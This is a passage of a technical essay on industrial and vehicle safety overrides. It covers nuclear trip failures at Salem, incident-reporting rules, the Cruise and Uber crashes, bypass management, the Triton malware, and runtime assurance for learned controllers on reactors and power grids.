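Just after midnight on 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither of the two breakers that should have cut the power to the control rods opened. The operators noticed and tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the signal. The reactor was at low power, and nothing was damaged.

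Either breaker would have been enough, but both failed from a common cause. The automatic signal cut the current to a small device in each breaker that should then have released the breaker, but both devices stuck after poor maintenance. The manual switch also energised a second device, which worked.

Investigators then looked at the records of an earlier shutdown, on 22 February. The water level had also fallen too low that evening, and the automatic trip had failed in the same way. The operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, for other reasons, and assumed that everything had worked. The plant's computer had printed the sequence of events, but nobody who read the printout recognised the failure, so the plant restarted with a protection system that could not shut it down automatically.

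In the first failure at Salem, the crew's prompt action hid the fact that the automatic override had not worked. A real demand tests the whole override, from the sensor to the breaker, more fully than most planned tests do, but only if someone checks whether the automatic part worked. After a failure like this, reviewers who check only whether the plant is now safe will conclude that it is and miss the fault.

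In July 1983, the NRC responded with Generic Letter 83-28, addressed to all American power reactors. Among other things, it called for a formal review after every unplanned shutdown. Plants had to specify who could authorise a restart, what training that person needed, and how reviewers would compare the recorded events with how the plant should have behaved. They also had to say when the decision needed an independent assessment and how they would preserve the evidence. For reactors with the type of breaker used at Salem, the NRC also wanted the automatic signal to operate the second release device. It proposed fining Salem's owner $850,000.

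Utilities now have a similar duty for remedial action schemes on power grids. Under PRC-012-2, the owner normally has 120 days after a scheme acts, or fails to act when expected, to help analyse its performance. The analysis must establish whether the scheme triggered when it should have, worked as designed, solved the problem and had any harmful side effects. The last two questions can reveal that a scheme triggered correctly and operated as designed but was the wrong response.

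### When the authorities have to know

An internal review can still miss or understate a fault, so regulators also require reports. Their rules differ most on whether they require a report when an override succeeds.

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) covers telephone reports from American nuclear plants, and its *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) covers the written reports that follow. NERC's standards PRC-004-6 and EOP-004-4 cover protection systems and major events on the North American grid. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the reporting rules for cars, and the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk AI systems in the European Union.

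| Rule | What must be reported or reviewed | Time limit | Does a correct override count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 | A reactor trip while the chain reaction is running | 4 hours | Yes, and so does a false trip |
| 10 CFR 50.72 | Genuine activation of certain other safety systems | 8 hours, or 4 if emergency cooling water enters the reactor system | Yes |
| 10 CFR 50.73 | Automatic or manual activation of the listed safety systems | 60 days after discovery | Yes, with exceptions for some false activations |
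| PRC-004-6 | A breaker opened by a protection system | 120 days for the owner to identify a misoperation | The owner reviews it, but corrects only misoperations |
| EOP-004-4 | A major event, such as an emergency disconnection of 100 MW or more of customers | 24 hours or the end of the next working day, whichever is later | Yes, if the event is large enough |
| NHTSA's order | A serious crash with an automated system in use up to 30 seconds before it | 5 days after notice | Only if there is a crash |
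| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for certain others | Probably not |

The nuclear rules don't require plants to report planned activations, such as tests. The NRC says it needs fast telephone reports because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. A plant also has to report immediately if its condition worsens during the event, or if it behaves in a way that the staff don't understand.

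The written report must give the known causes of any failures and human errors and list the safety systems that started, automatically or by hand. It must also mention similar earlier events at the plant and the planned corrections. A knowledgeable reader who has never seen the plant should be able to follow it. The NRC's newer licensing rules for commercial reactors have the same 60-day limit, according to the eCFR.

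When a deadline starts matters as much as its length. The 60 days for the nuclear report run from the discovery of the event. At Salem, nobody discovered the first failure until after the second, so a deadline of this kind would not have started when the first failure happened. Under PRC-004-6, the 120 days start when the breaker opens, and the owner must check whether the operation was correct. If the owner finds a misoperation but not its cause, it must keep investigating until it finds one or formally declares that it cannot. Once it has a cause, it has 60 days to draw up a corrective plan or explain why correction is not possible or worthwhile.

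NHTSA considers a company to have notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. The company must report the crash within five days of that notice if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. For cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle had to be towed away. Reports of less serious crashes of those cars are due by the 15th of the following month.

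The order covers systems that take over sustained driving, not emergency overrides in general. Under this order, if the emergency brake activates automatically while a person is driving, the maker does not have to report a resulting crash unless a covered system was in use in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. If drivers need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, some crashes that follow a bad handover will happen just after the 30 seconds have passed.

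In the same notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses and successful automatic interventions because of the extra work for companies. It now expects about 9,600 reports a year and allows two hours for each. Reporting a million successful interventions the same way would take two million hours, about 100 times the current total, so the objection to individual reports is sound. But manufacturers could easily submit a yearly count of activations for each model. NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage because it uses the order to find defects, not to compare technologies. Without activation counts or mileage, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often an override is wrong, as utilities do with the misoperation rate.

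The European rule is narrower still for infrastructure. A serious incident under the AI Act is a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit applies to these disruptions and to breaches of EU law that harm people across several member states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists some signs that a disruption is irreversible, such as the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. If an AI system blacked out a country for 16 hours and power was then restored, the disruption might not qualify as a serious incident, though any resulting deaths would.

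The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. By that definition, an override that works as designed is not an incident, even if a passenger breaks an arm when the train brakes. This reading is uncertain because the draft also counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident, and a passenger or driver may not expect an override even when it is correct.

Many grid and transport incidents may fall outside Article 73. Where other EU law already requires equivalent reports, the article requires providers of many high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the draft to mean that most critical-infrastructure incidents would fall under sector rules such as NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The European Commission first gave August 2026 as the article's start date, but The National Law Review reported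 in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which probably delays the reporting duty in practice.

### The Cruise crash

Reporting deadlines help only if the reports are complete. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping.

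Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Staying put would have been safer, because the taxi had no reliable information about where the woman was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision on a busy road, but the designers had let the taxi move without that information. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

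The next day, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. The staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but a poor internet connection interfered with the video in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

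California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October, ten days after the meeting.

The consequences came over the following year:

- On 24 October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company.
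- In 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report more about its operations.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that Cruise's managers set out to deceive them. This finding deserves some caution because Cruise was paying the firm and the company's later admission does not fit easily with it. Whether an omission is deliberate or careless, it leaves a regulator with the same incomplete information.

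Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA's current order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted ten days would cost at most $278,740. A company that fears losing its permits could find it cheaper to risk the fine than to report.

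### Who holds the record

When a system acts first and reports later, people give up prior control in exchange for the chance to review what it did. The regulators in San Francisco could not properly review the taxi's second movement, because Cruise held the video and the data and chose what to show them. When the party that acted also controls the record, a regulator may be reviewing only that party's assessment of its own conduct.

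NHTSA received proposals in 2026 to require independent verification of crash reports and rejected them. It wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and argues that checking them first would cause delay and extra work. It also compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and can open its own investigation. These are fair reasons not to delay the first report, but weaker ones for leaving the recording in the company's hands, since a car could send a copy of its data to a third party without delaying anything. The companies would have legitimate concerns about privacy and trade secrets, but the third party could keep the copy sealed until an investigator needed it.

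American nuclear plants already send some data directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A plant must switch on the data link within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The commission also has inspectors stationed at each plant. A fault on the grid usually leaves traces on equipment belonging to several companies, so one company's account is easier to check.

Article 73 of the AI Act also protects the record. It forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The draft guidance mentions software updates, changes to log files and switching off monitoring tools. This rule could clash with safety, because a company that finds a dangerous fault should correct it quickly in every other vehicle or plant. The company can comply and still correct the fault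 quickly by saving a complete copy of the old software and data, telling the authorities and then installing the correction.

Even an untouched log may be misleading if it contains only the controller's conclusions. Such a log from the San Francisco taxi would have recorded a side impact followed by a normal pull-over. An investigator also needs the camera images and other raw measurements, from before the override until well after it ends, to see what the controller got wrong.

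## Keeping the override tested, connected and secure

A log helps investigators only after an override has acted or visibly failed to act. Until then, a failed override looks the same as a working one. An operator soon notices a failure of normal control because the temperature drifts, but a trip valve that has rusted open has no visible effect until the reactor overheats and the valve needs to close.

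### Proof tests and what they miss

The electronics in a safety controller can detect some of their own faults. A proof test is a periodic check for dangerous faults that the electronics don't detect.

To test the high-temperature trip on the chemical reactor, technicians would get a permit, warn the control room and take the trip out of service. They would then simulate a rising temperature at the sensor and check that the controller trips at 180°C and the valve closes fully and in time. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* also includes returning the system to service and comparing the results with earlier tests. If the trip point was 180°C two years ago, 182°C last year and 184°C now, the sensor is drifting, even if each reading was acceptable.

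Technicians should record how the equipment performs before they clean or adjust it. If they free a sticky valve and then time it, the record will show a healthy valve.

The coverage of a test is the share of hidden dangerous failures it can find. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why coverage may be below 100%. Testing some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, would destroy them. Others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or can be tested only by exposing workers to toxic material or high pressure. The test may also be too simple to reveal every kind of failure, for example when one of two redundant channels has failed and the other hides it.

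The share of faults a test finds can matter more than how often the test is done. The 0.44% probability of failure on demand given earlier for a single sensor assumed that a yearly test finds every fault. Suppose instead that the test finds only 90% of faults, and the rest remain until the plant replaces the sensor after 20 years.

| Test interval | Sensor replaced after | Probability of failure on demand |
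|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 years | 1.27% |
| One month | 20 years | 0.91% |
| One year | 5 years | 0.61% |

The sensor falls from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1. Replacing it sooner helps more than testing it monthly instead of yearly, because the test misses the same faults at either interval.

### The padlock at Buncefield

A test can also disable the override. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in Britain, explains how a test disabled the switch that should have stopped a petrol tank overflowing at the Buncefield oil depot in December 2005.

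The switch had a test lever that technicians raised to simulate a full tank. Afterwards, they had to return it to the horizontal and padlock it there. The installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. Without it, the lever could drop below the horizontal after a successful test, leaving the switch unable to respond to the fuel.

The lever's low position was meant for switches that detect low fuel levels, so it had no purpose on this tank. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a padlock because nobody has to remember to fit it.

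The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. A single test from the button to the valves would have revealed the missing connection.

If one test in 200 leaves an override disabled until the next test, the probability of failure on demand rises by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the sensor's hidden failures contribute in the original example. Testing more often does not reduce this increase, because every test carries the same risk. A second person who knows what the working position looks like should therefore check the equipment after each test.

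### How to manage a bypass

Staff sometimes have to disable, or bypass, an override, for example to replace a sensor while the plant is running. The US rule for offshore oil and gas platforms, eCFR's *General platform operations*, permits a bypass only for startup, maintenance or testing, and only on the minimum number of devices. Staff must flag each bypassed device and monitor the function it normally performs.

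The rule requires bypasses to be temporary but sets no limit in hours, and it leaves most decisions about authorisation to the company. A plant therefore needs its own procedure. For the reactor's temperature sensor, it might work like this:

1. The technician submits a written request that identifies the sensor and gives the reason. Someone who understands the hazard, and who is not responsible for that day's production, approves it.
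2. The approval expires at a stated time, such as the end of the shift, and an alarm sounds if the bypass is still active. An extension needs approval from a more senior person.
3. The technician bypasses only the function that the work affects.
4. A named person watches an independent temperature reading and can shut the reactor down at once.
5. The control-room screen lists every active bypass. At shift change, the outgoing and incoming supervisors go through the list together and sign it.
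6. When the work is finished, the technician restores the sensor and tests the trip. A second person confirms that it is back in service and records the time.

When a bypass expires, an alarm should call someone to deal with it. The bypass should not end automatically while the sensor is disconnected, because that could cause a false trip.

The fourth step works only if the person has time to act. In the earlier example with a 40-second time budget, 36% of responses came too late. Someone assigned to watch one gauge should do better, but may still be a poor substitute for the trip. If so, the plant needs another automatic protection or has to stop the process during the work. The offshore rule similarly requires staff who bypass part of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance to provide equivalent protection.

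With two-of-three voting, the reliability of the trip while one sensor is out of service depends on how the controller treats that sensor. If the controller counts it as signalling danger, either of the other two can trip the reactor. If it counts the sensor as reading normal, both of the others must signal danger, and the failure of either one disables the trip.

The handover in the fifth step needs paid time and a form that covers the whole site. At Buncefield, supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes, but they weren't paid for it. Their form was designed for only one of the three pipelines and recorded conditions at the end of the shift, so it could easily leave out a gauge that had stuck and been freed hours earlier.

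### How often bypasses stay in place

Badly controlled bypasses are common enough to worry regulators, but the available evidence does not give a reliable rate. The US offshore safety regulator inspected five production platforms run by five companies (BSEE, 2025). Several had policies for recording bypasses, but their staff were not recording the bypasses properly. Some systems meant to store the data automatically were also not working.

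One company allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control-room operator and the installation manager. A device bypassed for 12 hours every month would be out of service 1.6% of the time, nearly four times the sensor's 0.44%. The plant's reliability calculation may not include this bypass time.

Convenient bypass functions also removed more protection than necessary. A pressure sensor may trip on both high and low pressure. Only the low-pressure trip interferes with startup, but staff often used a "maintenance bypass" that disabled both. Some platforms had selectors that bypassed a whole group of devices, with no preset list of which ones to bypass for each job.

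One platform was producing with its entire safety system bypassed. A project team had changed the controller's program during construction, when production was stopped, and nobody changed it back. A log of bypass requests might not have caught this, because the bypass was in the program. Staff would have needed to compare the program with the approved version before restarting.

BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Device Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* (2020) describes a cruder case, in which inspectors found a high-level safety device disabled with a zip tie, and mentions multiple improper bypasses across the Gulf of Mexico. Neither alert gives the number of bypasses inspectors examined, and five platforms are too few to represent the industry. The true rate could also be hard to measure because the worst bypasses go unrecorded.

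At Buncefield, staff knew by early April 2004 that the safety switch on the tank that later overflowed was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. These switches had failed rather than been deliberately bypassed, but the tanks were just as unprotected.

### From false trips to a disabled override

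People usually have a reason for disabling an override. Some companies that BSEE inspected said they had kept devices, including emergency shutdown devices at the boat landing, bypassed for long periods because waves and weather caused nuisance trips and alarms.

A temporary bypass can gradually become permanent. For example, rough seas may set off a level sensor several times in one night, so the shift bypasses it until morning. When the next storm sets it off again, the crew on duty bypasses it sooner. After a few months without an accident, leaving the bypass on seems harmless, although the platform may not have had an emergency in that time.

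Each shift sees only its own bypasses and quick fixes. At Buncefield, the tank gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. Only some of them logged the fault, so the manager never learned how often it happened. A plant should count repeated bypasses and quick fixes together and treat them as evidence of a faulty trigger. If waves are setting off the trigger, a filter that ignores level changes lasting a few seconds might be enough to fix it while keeping the protection in place.

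Designers can suppress an override too, and their decision then affects every vehicle or plant that uses the design.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator in the driver's seat and two automatic systems that could have braked. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why none of them prevented the crash.

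Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

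The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The delay gave the computer time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. It matched the veto window in the earlier scale of automation, except that the car did not alert the operator when it began.

After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

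The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and rarely reviewed the video it recorded of its operators.

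Besides delaying braking by one second, Uber limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph. With the limit four times as high, which Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A designer who removes a delay therefore also has to check what the override can achieve in the time gained.

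Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

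Uber's concern about false braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking. But Uber reduced the risk of false braking by relying more on a human operator, and it did little to make sure the operator was watching.

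Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's emergency braking on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph. This result does not show how the car would behave at 45 mph, where the system has to identify obstacles from farther away.

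### The Triton attack

An attacker may want an override to fail. In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to compromise Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The plant tripped in June and again in August, and nobody was hurt. Staff treated the June trip as an equipment fault and restarted the plant. In August, some controllers detected an inconsistency in their own operation and went to their safe state, which shut down part of the plant. Investigators then found the malicious software.

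The attackers probably caused the trips by mistake, since they could have stopped the plant in simpler ways. Controlling the safety controllers would have let them disable the protection and then cause a dangerous fault in the process, but their plan is uncertain. In 2022, US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute, who has not stood trial.

The June trip resembles the first failure at Salem, where staff also restarted without recognising what had happened. The review after an unexplained trip should include comparing the controller's program with a trusted copy. A proof test might not reveal tampering, because altered software could still pass it.

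Triton is another reason to keep safety controllers separate from normal control. An intruder who can reach the safety controllers through the plant's other networks may be able to interfere with the process and its protection at the same time. Extra controllers of the same type give little protection, since the intruder can alter all of them.

Complete isolation would also stop the safety controller from reporting its actions. A one-way link largely solves this because it carries data out to the control room but physically cannot carry commands back. Engineers still need to change the program occasionally, and they can do that in person with equipment they use for nothing else. The controllers in Saudi Arabia had a key switch to block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like a bypass, that position needs an alarm and a time limit. A mechanical relief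 valve provides some protection that no software can switch off.

### Remote stop functions

A remote stop lets someone outside a vehicle or plant halt it when the local operator can't, but an attacker can use it too. In August 2023, unauthorised people in Poland broadcast the railway's emergency stop signal by radio and stopped about 20 trains. Nobody was hurt, because a stopped train is usually safe.

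Stricter checks on who sent the command would have made this harder, but they could also block a genuine command. If a dispatcher's digital key has expired when two trains are approaching each other, the system will reject the stop command. For trains, it makes sense to accept some risk of malicious stops, while limiting each command to a small area and requiring the driver to restart the train on the spot.

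The same choice would be dangerous on a power grid, where the stop command itself causes the harm. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. A grid's stop command therefore needs strong checks and a limit on how much load one sender can disconnect.

The threshold formula is a poor guide to these decisions because it treats false trips as random, whereas an attacker can choose the worst moment and send the stop command everywhere at once. Repeated malicious stops could also lead staff to switch the function off, as the weather did on the offshore platforms. Recording the source of each stop command would help staff recognise an attack before they do that.

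## When the override is a learned model

A technician can check a conventional safety controller for tampering by comparing its program with a trusted copy, and can read the program to find, for example, the line that closes a feed valve at 180°C. Comparing copies also reveals tampering in a learned model, but reading the model doesn't show when it will act, because thousands or millions of internal numbers, adjusted during training on examples, together determine its output.

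The model can supply the trigger, the action or both. In a car, a trained camera system may recognise a pedestrian and trigger ordinary braking. On a power grid, a trained controller might also choose the action, for example by selecting which customers to disconnect.

### What training changes

Advance approval covers less when the override is a learned model. A person who approves a learned trigger knows what the override will do, but not every situation in which it will do it. If the action is learned, the person doesn't know what the override will do either. Retraining can also change the approved behaviour, so an approval should apply to only one version of the model.

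Engineers also can't calculate a learned model's failure rate as they would a valve's, from records of how often similar valves break. A learned model, which doesn't wear out, fails on inputs that its training did not prepare it for, and no component data show how often those will occur. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) add that a neural network has no design or code to analyse by traditional methods. Often engineers have only a set of training examples to check it against, rather than a conventional requirement.

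The remaining way to check the model is to test it. If it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the upper limit for SIL 2 therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, for SIL 3 about 3,000 and for SIL 4 about 30,000. The tests must also resemble the emergencies the model will face. No grid operator has recorded 3,000 near-blackouts, so most of the tests would come from a simulator, and one error in the simulator could affect all of those tests.

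A learned model also makes the report after an override harder to use. After a conventional trip, the report can show that two sensors read 181°C and 182°C against a limit of 180°C, and the operator can check a separate gauge. When a model combines 400 measurements, the report may show only an estimated 93% probability of an emergency, and the operator has nothing to compare that number with.

### Three arrangements

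How much these problems matter depends on what else stands between the model and the harm. The table uses load shedding as an example.

| Arrangement | What the model does | If the model is wrong | What engineers have to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends which customers to disconnect | The operator may follow bad advice | That the operator can check the advice in time |
| Action within enforced limits | Disconnects customers, while a simple controller can block it or take over | The grid runs less efficiently, if the limits and fallback are sound | The simple controller |
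| Last safeguard | Alone determines whether to disconnect anyone | Nothing else prevents the harm | The model itself |

Like any design that waits for approval, a learned model that advises the operator works only in emergencies slow enough for the operator to judge its advice.

Emergency braking in cars already comes close to the last arrangement. In many cars a trained model recognises the pedestrian, and nothing else will brake if the driver is looking away. This is easier to accept because older cars lacked this protection, so a missed pedestrian leaves the driver no worse off than before, unless the driver has come to rely on the system. When a learned model replaces a working relay, however, every emergency that the relay would have caught and the model misses is a new loss.

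### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance is the usual way to build the middle arrangement. A complex controller runs the process, and a simple, verified one takes over when a safety limit is near. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. Auto-GCAS has a similar structure, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

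Suppose a learned controller runs the chemical reactor close to the temperature that gives the best yield.

1. The designers set the monitored limit. Here it is 200°C, which the vessel must never exceed.
2. They work out the switching condition. The sensor may read 2°C too low. The monitor checks every two seconds, and the temperature can rise by 2°C in that time. After the switch, it can rise by another 16°C before the reaction dies down. These margins add up to 20°C, so the monitor switches at a reading of 180°C.
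3. The fallback closes the feed valve, turns the cooling fully on and ignores the learned controller.
4. The learned controller gets control back when an operator resets the system, as after any other trip.

The proof obligation concerns the monitor and the fallback. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the reactor within its limit. Engineers have to prove that $R$ has this property. They also have to prove that the monitor never lets a command take the reactor out of $R$ before the next check. For a state $x$, a command $a$ and an interval $\Delta$ between checks, the monitor may allow the command only if

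$$\text{Reach}(x,a,\Delta)\subseteq R$$

where Reach is the set of all states the reactor could pass through in that interval. If the reactor starts in $R$, it is still in $R$ at the next check, and therefore at every later one. This holds even if the learned controller gives the worst possible commands, which is why nobody has to verify the model itself.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such a layer because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The layer also helps the operator, because when the fallback fires, its report can give a temperature and a limit, as for any other trip.

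The model's quality still affects the risk. Suppose the fallback's hardware fails once in 1,000 demands. If the learned controller pushes the reactor to 180°C once a year, the fallback will fail to stop it about once in 1,000 years. If the controller does so every week, the fallback will fail about once in 19 years. Engineers therefore have to count how often the fallback takes over and treat a rising count as a fault in the model.

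### Where runtime assurance fails

A cautious proof can make the learned controller useless. If engineers could prove only that the temperature rises by no more than 36°C after a switch, the monitor would have to switch at 160°C, perhaps below the best operating temperature. For mobile robots, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem by providing several fallbacks and working out at run time where each one is safe, so the learned controller can operate in more situations. A safety filter adjusts the model's commands instead of replacing the model, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues note that filters need continual optimisation and can make the controls chatter, or change rapidly back and forth.

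A badly chosen limit is more dangerous, because the monitor protects only against what it measures. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a learned controller proposes an action for a power grid, and two checks can reject it. The first predicts the flow on each line and rejects the action if any flow would be too high. The second simulates the grid's frequency and rejects the action if the frequency would fall far enough to start load shedding. If either check rejects the action, conventional control takes over.

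Neither check covers voltage, so a controller that contributed to a voltage rise like the one in Spain in April 2025 could pass both until power stations began to disconnect. A series of accepted actions could bring the grid into a state from which conventional control can't recover, so the paper goes too far in arguing that the fallback keeps the worst case at the level of current industry practice.

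The monitor can also share the model's errors. If both read the same faulty sensor, as the flight computers did on Qantas Flight 72, the monitor may miss a danger or switch unnecessarily. If a learned camera system wrongly reports that the road is empty, a correct proof about braking distance does not help. Adding a second learned model may not help much, since models with similar training can make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults, which is a reason to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensors.

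Sometimes no verified fallback exists, which Alves and colleagues call the "never give up" problem. An autopilot normally disconnects when it loses reliable data, but an aircraft with a single busy pilot may need it to keep flying. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, no way of flying the aircraft could have been certified as safe, although the recommended procedure was to hold a constant pitch and thrust. On United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, the hydraulic controls failed completely, and the pilots steered with engine thrust. An adaptive controller might also steer this way, but nobody could certify it either.

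Alves and colleagues suggest relaxing the certification requirements for these situations, with safeguards to stop developers from using the relaxed requirements in cases that are difficult but certifiable. Developers would also have to show that the system does not enter this mode by mistake. The proposal is reasonable when the alternative is a certain crash, but it is a poor argument for putting a learned controller on a chemical reactor, because a reactor can shut down instead.

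### Switching when the model is uncertain

Some designs switch away from the learned model when its uncertainty is too high, rather than when a physical limit is reached. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes such a design for local electricity networks. The method tests the model on data held out of training and marks as critical the states in which the model performs worse than a reference policy by more than a set margin. It then sets an uncertainty threshold that catches a chosen share of those states. In service, a conventional optimisation program takes over whenever the model's uncertainty reaches the threshold.

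Suppose the data contain 50 critical states and the designers set the threshold to catch 49 of them, a miss rate of 2%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence, even if future states come from the same mix. It could be higher in unfamiliar emergencies, because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

Alves and colleagues mention a check that depends less on the model's confidence, in which a simple program learns the boundary of the training data and tests whether the current situation falls inside it. Neither method proves that the fallback will work, so uncertainty is better used as an additional reason to switch than as the only one.

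### Learned control of power grids

There is a good case for letting emergency actions adapt to the situation. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025), disconnecting the same customers stops one simulated attack on a small test grid but makes another worse. Conventional load shedding disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls to preset levels. According to *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025), American schemes must handle a gap of up to 25% between load and generation. A controller that recognised the disturbance might disconnect fewer people.

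Recent experiments test learned controllers on several related tasks:

- *RL2Grid* (2025) is a benchmark in which models reconfigure a simulated grid to keep it running.
- *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes tests in which a simulated opponent attacks the grid.
- *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measures how random perturbations affect a model that relieves overloaded lines.
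- *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) steadies generators after a short circuit has tripped a line.
- *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) keeps line flows and oscillations within bounds as demand varies.

In the table, a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.

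| Work | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL2Grid* | 14-bus grid | 74% survival for the plain version of the same algorithm | 99% survival for the best version |
| *RL2Grid* | 118-bus grids | 4% survival for the plain version of the same algorithm | 28% survival for the best version |
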